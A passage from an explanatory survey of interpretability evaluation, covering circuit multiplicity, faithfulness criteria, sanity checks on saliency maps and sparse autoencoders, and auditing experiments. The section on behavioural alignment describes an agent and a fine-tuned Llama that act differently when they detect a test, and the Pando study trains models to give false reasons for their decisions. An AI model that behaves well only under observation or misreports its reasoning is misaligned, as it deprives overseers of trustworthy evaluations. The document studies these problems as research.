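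They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. There can be so many because the reader decides which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If activations above 0.2 count as 1, the neuron computes "a or b", but if only those above 0.6 do, it computes "a and b".

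Méloux and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, which starts with a formula and uses interchange interventions to find neurons that behave like its steps. They tested only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each formula. Most of the 45,702 explanations from the two approaches are incompatible, although Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same formula in different neurons.

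Larger networks had more explanations. The median network had 38 circuit readings with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. No network had only one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, perhaps because fewer neurons were available for each task. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

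These experiments make it easy for explanations to pass. The task has only four basic inputs, and the circuit test checks only the answers. A stricter test, such as a worst-case search or a compact proof, would probably reject many of the circuits. But the interchange test is already one of the stricter tests in common use, and more than one explanation passed it.

Something similar happens with a real language model. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would report the same mechanism, as an auditor would need them to. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the "general logic" of high-risk systems, and a circuit might seem to provide it. Mahale searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, including the search method, the replacement values, the score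 and the wording of the prompts. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers perform the task and how many components they use.

Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit that met the required score. Two of these chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers, and the next most common to a few components in the late layers.

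Some of this disagreement is expected, because changing the type of replacement value changes the question being tested. The circuits also ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers they included, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The search therefore finds something real, but an auditor could hardly rely on it. Mahale also considered whether the circuits might be different versions of the same computation, but they didn't behave alike either (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement). The study covers one model and one task.

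### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some researchers reply that we have no reason to expect a single correct explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions the assumption that a network has one true decomposition and points out that a system can have mechanisms at several levels. For example, a description of a computer's transistors doesn't conflict with a description of its software. But this reply doesn't account for the results of Méloux and colleagues, who compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail.

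Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers select for both accuracy and small size. The paper gives an example of two equally simple explanations that are mirror images of each other, so researchers can't use simplicity to choose between them. It adds that researchers who believe a network implements one particular algorithm need evidence that singles that algorithm out.

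Méloux and colleagues discuss the more practical view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

How much uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Either formula is enough to predict the answers of the "exclusive or" network. But an engineer who wants to remove a dangerous ability by deleting a circuit needs to know whether another circuit can do the same job. An auditor who reports that a decision depends on the early layers is wrong if it depends on the late ones.

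### Matching any algorithm to any network

An interchange test needs a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes, a perfect match exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

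- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The "exclusive or" example shows why this works. Suppose a network uses the formula that starts with "a and not b", and a researcher wants to show that it computes "a or b". Both inputs can still be recovered from its activations, so a complicated enough map can calculate "a or b" from them. When the researcher changes the value of "a or b", the map can turn that change into whichever activations lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. The network then passes the test even though only the map computes "a or b".

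Sutter and colleagues describe the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map in practice, so they tried to train some. In language models with random weights, which can't identify indirect objects, their maps achieved 100% agreement with an algorithm that does. The models' failure at the task breaks the fifth assumption, but it didn't prevent a match. However, agreement was low when the test sentences used names missing from the training sentences, so testing on new names would have exposed the flaw in these particular maps.

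The usual remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search, which makes a perfect score harder to get by accident. As a language model with 410 million parameters learned the indirect-object task, agreement under a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's skill, while agreement under the most complicated map was nearly perfect from the start. This suggests that the linear map was picking up something the model had learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally.

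A simple map, such as a linear one, may also miss a variable that the network stores in a curved pattern. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) described small networks that store variables this way, but reported no known example in a pretrained large language model. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also find a variable that isn't there, by linking unrelated features into an imitation of it. With a somewhat more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Restricting the map is therefore sensible, but a high score still depends on an assumption about how the network stores information.

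### What behaviour can show about a model's aims

People who evaluate AI systems often want to know whether a model is aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers intend in every situation, including those they never tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that tests of behaviour alone can't establish this. The argument has three premises:

1. The tests cover a finite number of situations.
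2. A model may act differently when it picks up clues that it is in a test.
3. There are two possible sets of aims that lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere.

So no test result can show which aims the model has. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that must cross a bridge over lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, the bridge has blue guardrails. One possible agent avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe route when it detects enough guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. They behave identically in the tests, but only half of the layouts in real use have guardrails, and in the other half the second agent takes the shortcut.

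The third premise already contains most of the conclusion, so the argument provides little evidence about how likely training is to produce the second agent. Santos-Grueiro did build something like it by fine-tuning a small Llama model to comply when a prompt clearly signals a test and to behave differently when the signal is only implicit. Behavioural tests are still useful despite the argument, because they can reveal failures and show how a model behaves in the situations they cover.

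Better tests can also limit the problem. Santos-Grueiro derives the bound

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2I)

where I measures how much the model's observations reveal about whether it is in a test. If I is 0.02, the probability of any action can differ by at most √0.04 = 0.2 between the tests and real use. If I is 0, behaviour can't differ at all. When the clues are obvious, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

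Access to the model's internals could show researchers what to test. A researcher who found a guardrail signal that influenced the agent's route could suppress it and see whether the agent headed for the lava. Removing the guardrails from the layout would test the same thing, but only someone who already suspected that they mattered would think to do it. Santos-Grueiro warns that nobody yet knows how to show that an internal feature represents robust alignment rather than a shallow rule that happens to work in the tests. The results of Méloux and colleagues are another reason for caution, because internal evidence can rule out some accounts of a model's aims but may still leave several.

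### Deleting parts of the input

Explanations of a single decision often just list the words or features that mattered most. In 2020 Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for such lists. If s(x) is the probability that a model gives its answer on input x, and R is the set of words in the explanation, then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

A high comprehensiveness score means the answer depends on the chosen words, and a low sufficiency score means those words are enough to produce the answer. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a film review is positive. Deleting "wonderful" lowers this to 40%, and keeping only "wonderful" lowers it to 80%. The word has a comprehensiveness of 0.5 and a sufficiency of 0.1, which are both good scores.

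If the review also contained "superb", deleting "wonderful" might hardly change the model's answer, so the comprehensiveness of "wonderful" could be close to 0 even though the model used it. Deleting words also produces text that the model may never have encountered, so the change in its answer may be partly due to the broken sentence. Tests that replace components inside a network have the same two weaknesses.

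### Three criteria with three winners

The two deletion scores can also disagree about which explanation is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, demonstrate this with a four-feature model that gives a score of 20 when all features are present. They compare the deletion scores with a third criterion, "infidelity", for explanations that assign each feature a number. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the changes predicted from these numbers and the actual changes.

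In this example, removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The table compares three explanations, using the two features with the highest numbers to calculate the deletion scores.

| Numbers for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Score with only these | Score without these | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
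|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 19 | 14 | **0** |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | **13** | 15 | 25.5 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 | **19** | 28 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. Features 2 and 3 score best on sufficiency because they preserve more of the score by themselves (20 − 7 = 13, against 20 − 6 = 14 for features 3 and 4). Features 3 and 4 score best on comprehensiveness because removing them lowers the score more (20 − 1 = 19, against 20 − 5 = 15). The explanation with perfect infidelity is the worst of the three on both deletion scores. It correctly predicts the effect of removing one feature, but the features have very different effects in combination.

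None of these numbers is a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria differ because the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims. A list of two features could mean that the answer depends on them or that they are enough to determine it. To make the differences explicit, they describe eight criteria, including the five below, in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to combine the assessments.

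| Criterion | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the chosen features | A large drop in the score is good | None, as there is one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The input with only the chosen features | A small drop is good | None, as there is one comparison |
| Infidelity | Inputs altered at random in a specified way | The predicted change should match the actual one | Average of squared errors |
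| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | The actual drop, paired with the sum of the features' numbers | Correlation |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Inputs with more and more of the top features disturbed | A large drop is good | Average |

Which choices are right depends on how people will use the explanation. American lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. In 2022 researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by dividing the gap between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. The method assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a letter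 with two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the record of credit use was wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Measuring the effect of correcting one factor at a time can also miss factors that matter. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting just one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a general solution, but they ask whoever chooses a criterion to state the choices behind it and justify them for the case at hand.

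This makes it easier to see what people are disagreeing about, but only for explanations in terms of inputs. Every criterion that Shanklin and colleagues analyse uses only the model's outputs, so networks using either of the two "exclusive or" formulas would get the same results. The criteria can test claims about which inputs matter, but not about how the network processes them.

### Measuring five things instead of one

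Sun (2026) concludes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that no single measure is enough for all tasks, partly because an explanation can be faithful, convincing or useful without being all three. Barez and colleagues propose that every study of internal mechanisms report five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between the two |
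| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of inputs on which changing these parts has a noticeable effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds, settings and paraphrased inputs |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | The three scores below |
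| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | How much better people predict the model's behaviour with it than without it |

With M as a measure of how well the model performs the behaviour, the causal scores are

necessity = 1 − M(identified parts replaced) / M(intact model)

sufficiency = M(everything else replaced) / M(intact model)

specificity = effect on this behaviour / total effect on this and other behaviours

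The scores can still mislead. The three name movers in GPT-2 small would score only 0.05 for necessity, because other heads can take over their job. Specificity depends on which other behaviours the researcher includes. If replacing a circuit has an effect of 3 on its own task and 0.5 on each of two others, its specificity is 3/4 = 0.75. If the researcher includes ten such tasks instead of two, it falls to 3/8, or about 0.38.

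Barez and colleagues also recommend that researchers choose the behaviour and the criteria for success in advance, compare the results with simple baselines such as random parts of the same size, and report failures. Following these recommendations would make several common problems much easier to spot. Testing stability would reveal whether a circuit changes with the random seed, and testing completeness would reveal whether it works only on a few well-chosen prompts. A study with volunteers would show whether a convincing label helps anyone predict what the model will do.

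Scores on all five dimensions would not by themselves settle whether an explanation is right. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas could be just as reasonable, that the thresholds for success are somewhat arbitrary, and that measuring all five dimensions is expensive, especially when it involves people. A method can also do well on one task and badly on another. They also don't say how to weigh a circuit with high sufficiency and poor stability against one with low sufficiency and good stability.

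Even good results on all five dimensions might not single out one explanation. Two of the 85 circuits in the "exclusive or" network could have the same scores. If repeated searches found different circuits, a low stability score would reveal the problem, but a search that always picked the same circuit by some arbitrary rule would look stable. None of the five dimensions measures whether an explanation matches the correct one. Researchers can check that only when they already know how the network works.

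## Experiments where the answer is known or there is nothing to find

Researchers usually don't know the correct explanation of a network, but they can test explanation methods on networks where they do. They plant a rule in a network and check whether the method finds it. They can also apply the method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the resulting explanation looks as good as one for a trained network, then looking good is not evidence that the method has found something the trained network learned.

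### Simple models, compiled programs and trained circuits

The easiest way to know the answer is to test a method on a model that people can already read. DFKI's catalogue of such tests lists linear regressions, decision trees and small neural networks with weights set by hand. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, used two standard classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes. If P is the probability of "yes", logistic regression computes

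log(P / (1 − P)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

In a linear model, each feature contributes its weight times its value, so its true contribution is known. Researchers compared these contributions across 20 datasets with explanations from LIME, SHAP and permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with values from other records. In some cases, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had little or negative correlation with the true rankings.

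The best method depended on how similarity was measured. Permutation importance came closest in the order of the features, and LIME came closest in distance. Suppose the true contributions are 10, 2 and 1. An explanation of 5, 1 and 0.5 has the right order, but it is further from the truth than 10, 1 and 2, which has the wrong order. The "true" contributions are also debatable, because weight times value compares a feature with zero, whereas SHAP compares it with typical values in the data. This may be one reason rescaling the data affected the results so much.

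These classifiers have no layers, so they can't test methods that look inside a network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a working transformer. The compiler uses MLP blocks for operations on a single position and attention heads for operations that move information between positions. It gives every variable its own entries in the residual stream. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx", the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP block marks each "x" with a 1, and a later attention head averages the marks. Anyone can check an explanation of this network against the program.

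Trained networks are rarely as tidy as compiled ones. To make compiled networks more like them, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer numbers. The letter-counting network worked just as well with 6 numbers as with 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate too, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 means the same direction. The original had a separate entry for each position a number could move to, while the compressed version apparently stored the position as a single number. The program it was compiled from therefore no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar for a method, not as full validation.

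*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers, each trained in a way that forces it to use a given circuit. The training rewards a network for matching the circuit under interchange interventions and penalises any influence from components outside the circuit. An earlier version without the penalty failed to produce networks that implemented the circuits correctly. In tests on these networks, ACDC found the true circuits much better than subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the network's parts, and about as well as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

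These weights are more natural than a compiler's, but each network runs only one algorithm, while a language model does many things at once. *InterpBench* argues that a method that fails on such small networks will not give faithful results on advanced language models. This is reasonable for circuit searches, since one isolated algorithm should be easier to find than many tangled ones. Success on the small networks is much weaker evidence about how a method will do on larger models.

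### Rules hidden in 720 language models

Finding a planted circuit doesn't show that a method is more useful than asking the model. If a language model describes its own rule when prompted, an investigator with an internal tool may succeed without needing it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) called this the "elicitation confounder" and designed a large experiment to control for it.

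They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions. The copies decided whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violated a policy. Each case had ten fields, such as a car's brand, price and condition. Each copy learned its own randomly generated decision tree, which used between one and four of the fields, and had to follow it on more than 95% of test cases. The copies formed three groups of 240:

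- The first group learned only the decisions.
- The second also learned to give true reasons, such as "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70".
- The third learned to give false reasons, taken from another tree that used entirely different fields.

An AI investigator then received ten random cases with the copy's decisions, plus one tool's output on those cases. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule to explain the copy's decisions, and GPT-4.1 used that rule to predict its decisions in 90 other cases. To get the copy's own reasons, Zhong and colleagues started its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and had it complete the sentence. The table shows how often GPT-4.1's predictions were correct.

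| What the investigator had | No reasons trained | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the copy's stated reasons | 76.4% | **81.8%** | 73.1% |
| Also relevance patching | **79.7%** | 79.4% | **78.7%** |
| Also ordinary gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Also the logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Also sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
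| Also circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the copies gave true reasons, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. In the other two groups, the two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The gains are not large compared with the 90% margins of error, which are about two points either way, but both gradient methods beat the ten decisions alone in all three groups.

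The gradient methods helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting decisions. Zhong and colleagues scored the choice of fields with F1, which is 100% if the investigator names all the relevant fields and no others. In the group without reasons, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. An investigator who knows the fields must still work out how the tree uses them, and a four-field tree has 15 decision points, many with their own numerical threshold. On these trees, relevance patching raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7% but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Copying the decision from the most similar of the ten cases, without using any rule, gave 59.0% accuracy.

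### Why only the gradients helped

Zhong and colleagues suggest that most of the tools showed what the cases were about rather than how the copy decided them. To test this, they turned each tool's output into a score for each field of a car, such as its brand, and measured what the scores depended on. Whether a field belonged to the copy's rule explained 55.5% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores and 19.0% in the ordinary gradient scores. It explained only 2.3% in the logit-lens scores, where 46.8% of the variation depended on which field was being scored. The logit lens might therefore give "brand" a high score whether or not the copy used the brand.

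In one example, the copy approved a car if and only if it was used. For a used BMW, relevance patching gave the car's condition the highest score. One way of selecting autoencoder features returned many with labels about BMW, car models and vehicle safety. Some labels mentioned condition, but the investigator couldn't tell which features the copy was using and which were active only because the text was about a car.

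This account is convincing for gradients, which directly measure how sensitive the decision is to each field. It is weaker for autoencoders, because Zhong and colleagues scored a field by looking for features whose labels mentioned it. The earlier test with ten groups of similar features showed that such labels can be a poor guide to what a feature does, so they may partly explain the failure. The features also came from dictionaries trained on Gemma before it learned the rule. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning, which might have kept the copies closer to the original Gemma, didn't help. The analysis of scores did not cover circuit tracing, whose output the researchers had to filter and cut to about 200,000 tokens.

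They also had an AI agent, Claude Code, try to improve the investigator. It tested 78 versions in about 25 hours. Many of them used autoencoder features, attention weights or other internal signals. The best version beat relevance patching by only one or two points, and the agent found no new source of information about the rule.

### How much a tool could add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can contribute:

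0 ≤ best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision on a new case beyond what the ten decisions, the stated reasons and the new case itself reveal. If the tool adds no information, I is 0 and the best possible accuracy stays the same. The proof bounds the gain in accuracy by the average change in the estimated probability of "yes", then uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to limit that change when I is small.

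For example, suppose the best estimate without the tool is a 60% chance of "yes", so guessing "yes" is right 60% of the time. Suppose the tool changes the estimate to 90% half the time and to 30% the other half. The best guesses are then right 90% and 70% of the time, or 80% on average. Here I is about 0.205, so the limit is √0.1025, or about 32 percentage points, and the actual gain is 20.

The limit explains why true reasons leave less for a tool to add, but it applies to a perfect investigator, and GPT-5.1 was not perfect. Zhong and colleagues also tried a program with no language model and no internal access. It generated 200,000 possible decision trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten decisions and combined the votes of the rest. It was right 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% of the time in the three groups, two to three and a half points better than GPT-5.1 with the same ten decisions.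 In the group with false reasons, it did about as well as relevance patching. The program had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a tree. Even so, better reasoning about the decisions can evidently improve accuracy about as much as looking inside the model. Relevance patching was still clearly better at identifying the fields, with an F1 of 78.4% against the program's 68.0% in the group without reasons.

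The investigator couldn't choose its ten cases either. Zhong and colleagues established which fields mattered to a copy by changing one field at a time and checking whether the decision changed, which requires no internal access. An investigator who could ask follow-up questions might do the same. *Pando* therefore measures how much internal tools help when the investigator sees few decisions and can't choose the cases. In the groups without true reasons, relevance patching's lead grew to about ten points when the investigator saw only three decisions instead of ten, and it shrank as the number of decisions increased.

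The copies were also small, the rules were shallow and every relevant fact appeared in the prompt under a clear name. Zhong and colleagues think this makes the negative results more worrying, because real models should be harder to audit. That is true for rules like these, but gradients are particularly well suited to finding which parts of the input matter. Autoencoders might be more useful for finding something that no prompt mentions, such as the hidden aims that researchers plant for auditing games.

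### Heatmaps that barely change when the network does

A planted rule tests whether a method finds something that is there. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the opposite case, where there is nothing to find, using saliency maps (a common name for image heatmaps). They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change when the weights are replaced.

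Plain gradient maps changed when the model's weights were randomized, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together, failed in the same way.

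In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. Their network memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the images, but it couldn't learn a real connection between images and labels. Gradient maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation's maps changed somewhat, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as if it supported the answer.

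Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a standard tool that outlines the objects in a picture without using a classifier. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird" because people expect the bird to matter. But a method that only draws outlines can't help anyone debug the network.

After much of the network was randomised, the maps from integrated gradients and from the product of input and gradient still appeared to show the bird. But when the researchers ranked the pixels by their signed values, the correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A row of four pixels shows how this can happen. If the pixels are 0, 0, 5 and 5 and the gradients are 2, −1, 1 and −3, the products are 0, 0, 5 and −15. With random gradients of −2, 1, −1 and 2, they are 0, 0, −5 and 10. Both maps highlight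 the last two pixels, because the first two products are zero whatever the gradients are. The signs of the last two reverse, but many heatmaps don't display signs.

A method that fails the weight test is unsuitable for any purpose that depends on what the network learned, at least on the kind of images tested. Passing the test shows much less, because a map of random dots could depend on the weights, and so change completely when they changed, without explaining anything.

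Later studies questioned what a failure means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. In a photograph of a single object, the map for a trained network should highlight the object, but a method that tends to highlight objects will do so with random weights too, so the two maps may look alike even if the first is correct. To avoid this, the study used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object for the trained network and produced a visibly different map for the random one, so it passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results can depend on how researchers generate the random weights.

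The modified test combines both kinds of experiment, because the researchers know which object matters and have a random network for comparison. It weakens the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network altogether. But a user looking at an ordinary photograph still can't tell whether the map reflects the network or just the picture.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained autoencoders on the trained network and on three untrained versions of it:

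- one with all the weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread
- one that was the same except that it kept the trained matrices for converting between tokens and vectors
- one with the weights the model had before training began

As a control, they also gave the trained network a new random vector every time a token appeared, so repeats of the same token had different vectors.

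They then took 100 features from each autoencoder and had a version of Llama 3.1 70B label them. They scored each label by showing the model text with certain tokens marked and asking it to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and untrained networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of reconstruction were also often similar. In the smallest model, untrained networks scored relatively low.

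In the untrained networks, a typical feature responded to one word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". Such features are easy to label, and an autoencoder can find them because even a random network gives each word a consistent vector. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate labels. One responded to phrases about economic development and business. The average score doesn't reflect this difference because recognising "papers" counts as much as recognising an abstract idea.

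Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may simply preserve the structure of language. If an activation x is a sum of a few directions from a large set D, then x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the few non-zero entries in z are the same, so an autoencoder can still find them. In experiments with small networks, random layers with nonlinear neurons sometimes even seemed to make the data sparser. Heap and colleagues do not settle which effect matters more in transformers.

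Two earlier studies had found a clear difference between trained and random networks. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* used a single-layer transformer, and the other study used transformers trained on board games. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare as most words are. An autoencoder might therefore find less in a random network given chess than in one given text.

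The experiment shows that a high average label score is not enough evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned. Anyone who reports such a score should also report the score for a random version of the same network. The researchers don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

Some measures do differ between trained and random networks. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how strongly each feature after an MLP block depends on each feature before it. In trained networks, each output feature depended on relatively few input features, and the connections were always much sparser than in random networks. Their method, which trains autoencoders to make these connections sparse, also gave a larger improvement on trained networks. The effect of training apparently shows more clearly in the connections between features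 than in how easy the features are to label.

### Random features in a trained network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they froze the features' directions at random values and trained only the encoder, which decides when each feature is active. In another, they froze the encoder's weights at random values, except for the thresholds, and trained the directions. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

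Using activations from Gemma-2-2B, they compared these versions with fully trained autoencoders on four common measures. Their headline scores for the baselines were close to those of the trained autoencoders:

| Measure | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
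| Success at changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

For instance, the last measure tests whether editing the features for "Paris" can make the model place the city in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

The small gaps come largely from the soft-frozen version, which is not very random. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned, about thirty times what chance would give. The strictly random versions did clearly worse on some measures. One design explained 0.58 of the variation with fixed random directions and 0.85 when fully trained. In the test of changing facts, fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 and full training scored 0.72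 to 0.74.

In one comparison of how well features detect concepts, however, fixed random directions did as well as full training, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of features. Their autoencoders had 73,728, so some will match almost any concept by chance, and the test uses the best match. A good score on this test alone is therefore weak evidence that training discovered the concept.

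Barely beating these baselines doesn't show that a new autoencoder's learned directions matter. A wide margin is better evidence, though the autoencoder could still have found the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

They also tested autoencoders on planted features. They created artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the right number of features and level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variation. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the planted features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input,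 found 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% and the other three found almost none, although those three still explained roughly two-thirds of the variation.

The task may be unusually hard, since it has 32 features per dimension. Heap and colleagues planted only two per dimension (512 features in 256 dimensions), and a standard autoencoder with suitable settings recovered them almost perfectly. Nobody knows how many features per dimension a real language model has, so it is unclear which result is more representative. Either way, a researcher who saw only that an autoencoder explained 71% of the variation couldn't tell whether it had found 7% of the features or 43%.

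## Whether explanations help people, auditors and developers

Even when nobody can check an explanation against the truth, researchers can measure whether it helps people with a task. The simplest task is predicting the model's behaviour, and an explanation's simulatability is how much better people do this with it than without it. If volunteers guess a bank model's decisions on 20 new applications and get 13 right on average, while a second group that has also read an explanation averages 17, the explanation has raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. The first group is essential because people can often guess a sensible model's answers without an explanation.

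### Predicting what a model will do

Bastani and colleagues tested how well people could read the decision trees they had extracted from black-box models. They showed 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning two shadow models of the same diabetes classifier: a 31-node tree and a much shorter list of if-then rules. The students answered five questions about each, such as which patients a stop-smoking programme should target.

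Participants did better with the tree than with the list, and a gap this large would be unlikely if the two formats were equally readable (p = 0.02). On one question, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the list. To answer it correctly with the list, they had to notice that only the first three lines applied to patients taking arthritis medication. In a second task, about a program that balances a pole on a cart, the difference between a tree and a set of rules was not statistically significant.

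Every group had an explanation, so the study compares two formats and doesn't measure simulatability. The students also had to say what the tree or the list predicted, not what the original model predicted. Bastani and colleagues checked four of the diabetes questions against the original model. The tree matched it on all four and the list on three, so a student who read the list perfectly would still have been wrong about the original model on one question.

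The tree also helped a physician find a flaw in the original model. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree rated those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. The physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have acted to prevent diabetes. The records were consistent with this, since similar patients with no previous visit had a higher risk. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the original model had the same pattern. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat could have withdrawn care from patients whose risk was low because of that care. This is one discovery by one expert, so it doesn't show how often such trees help people find real flaws.

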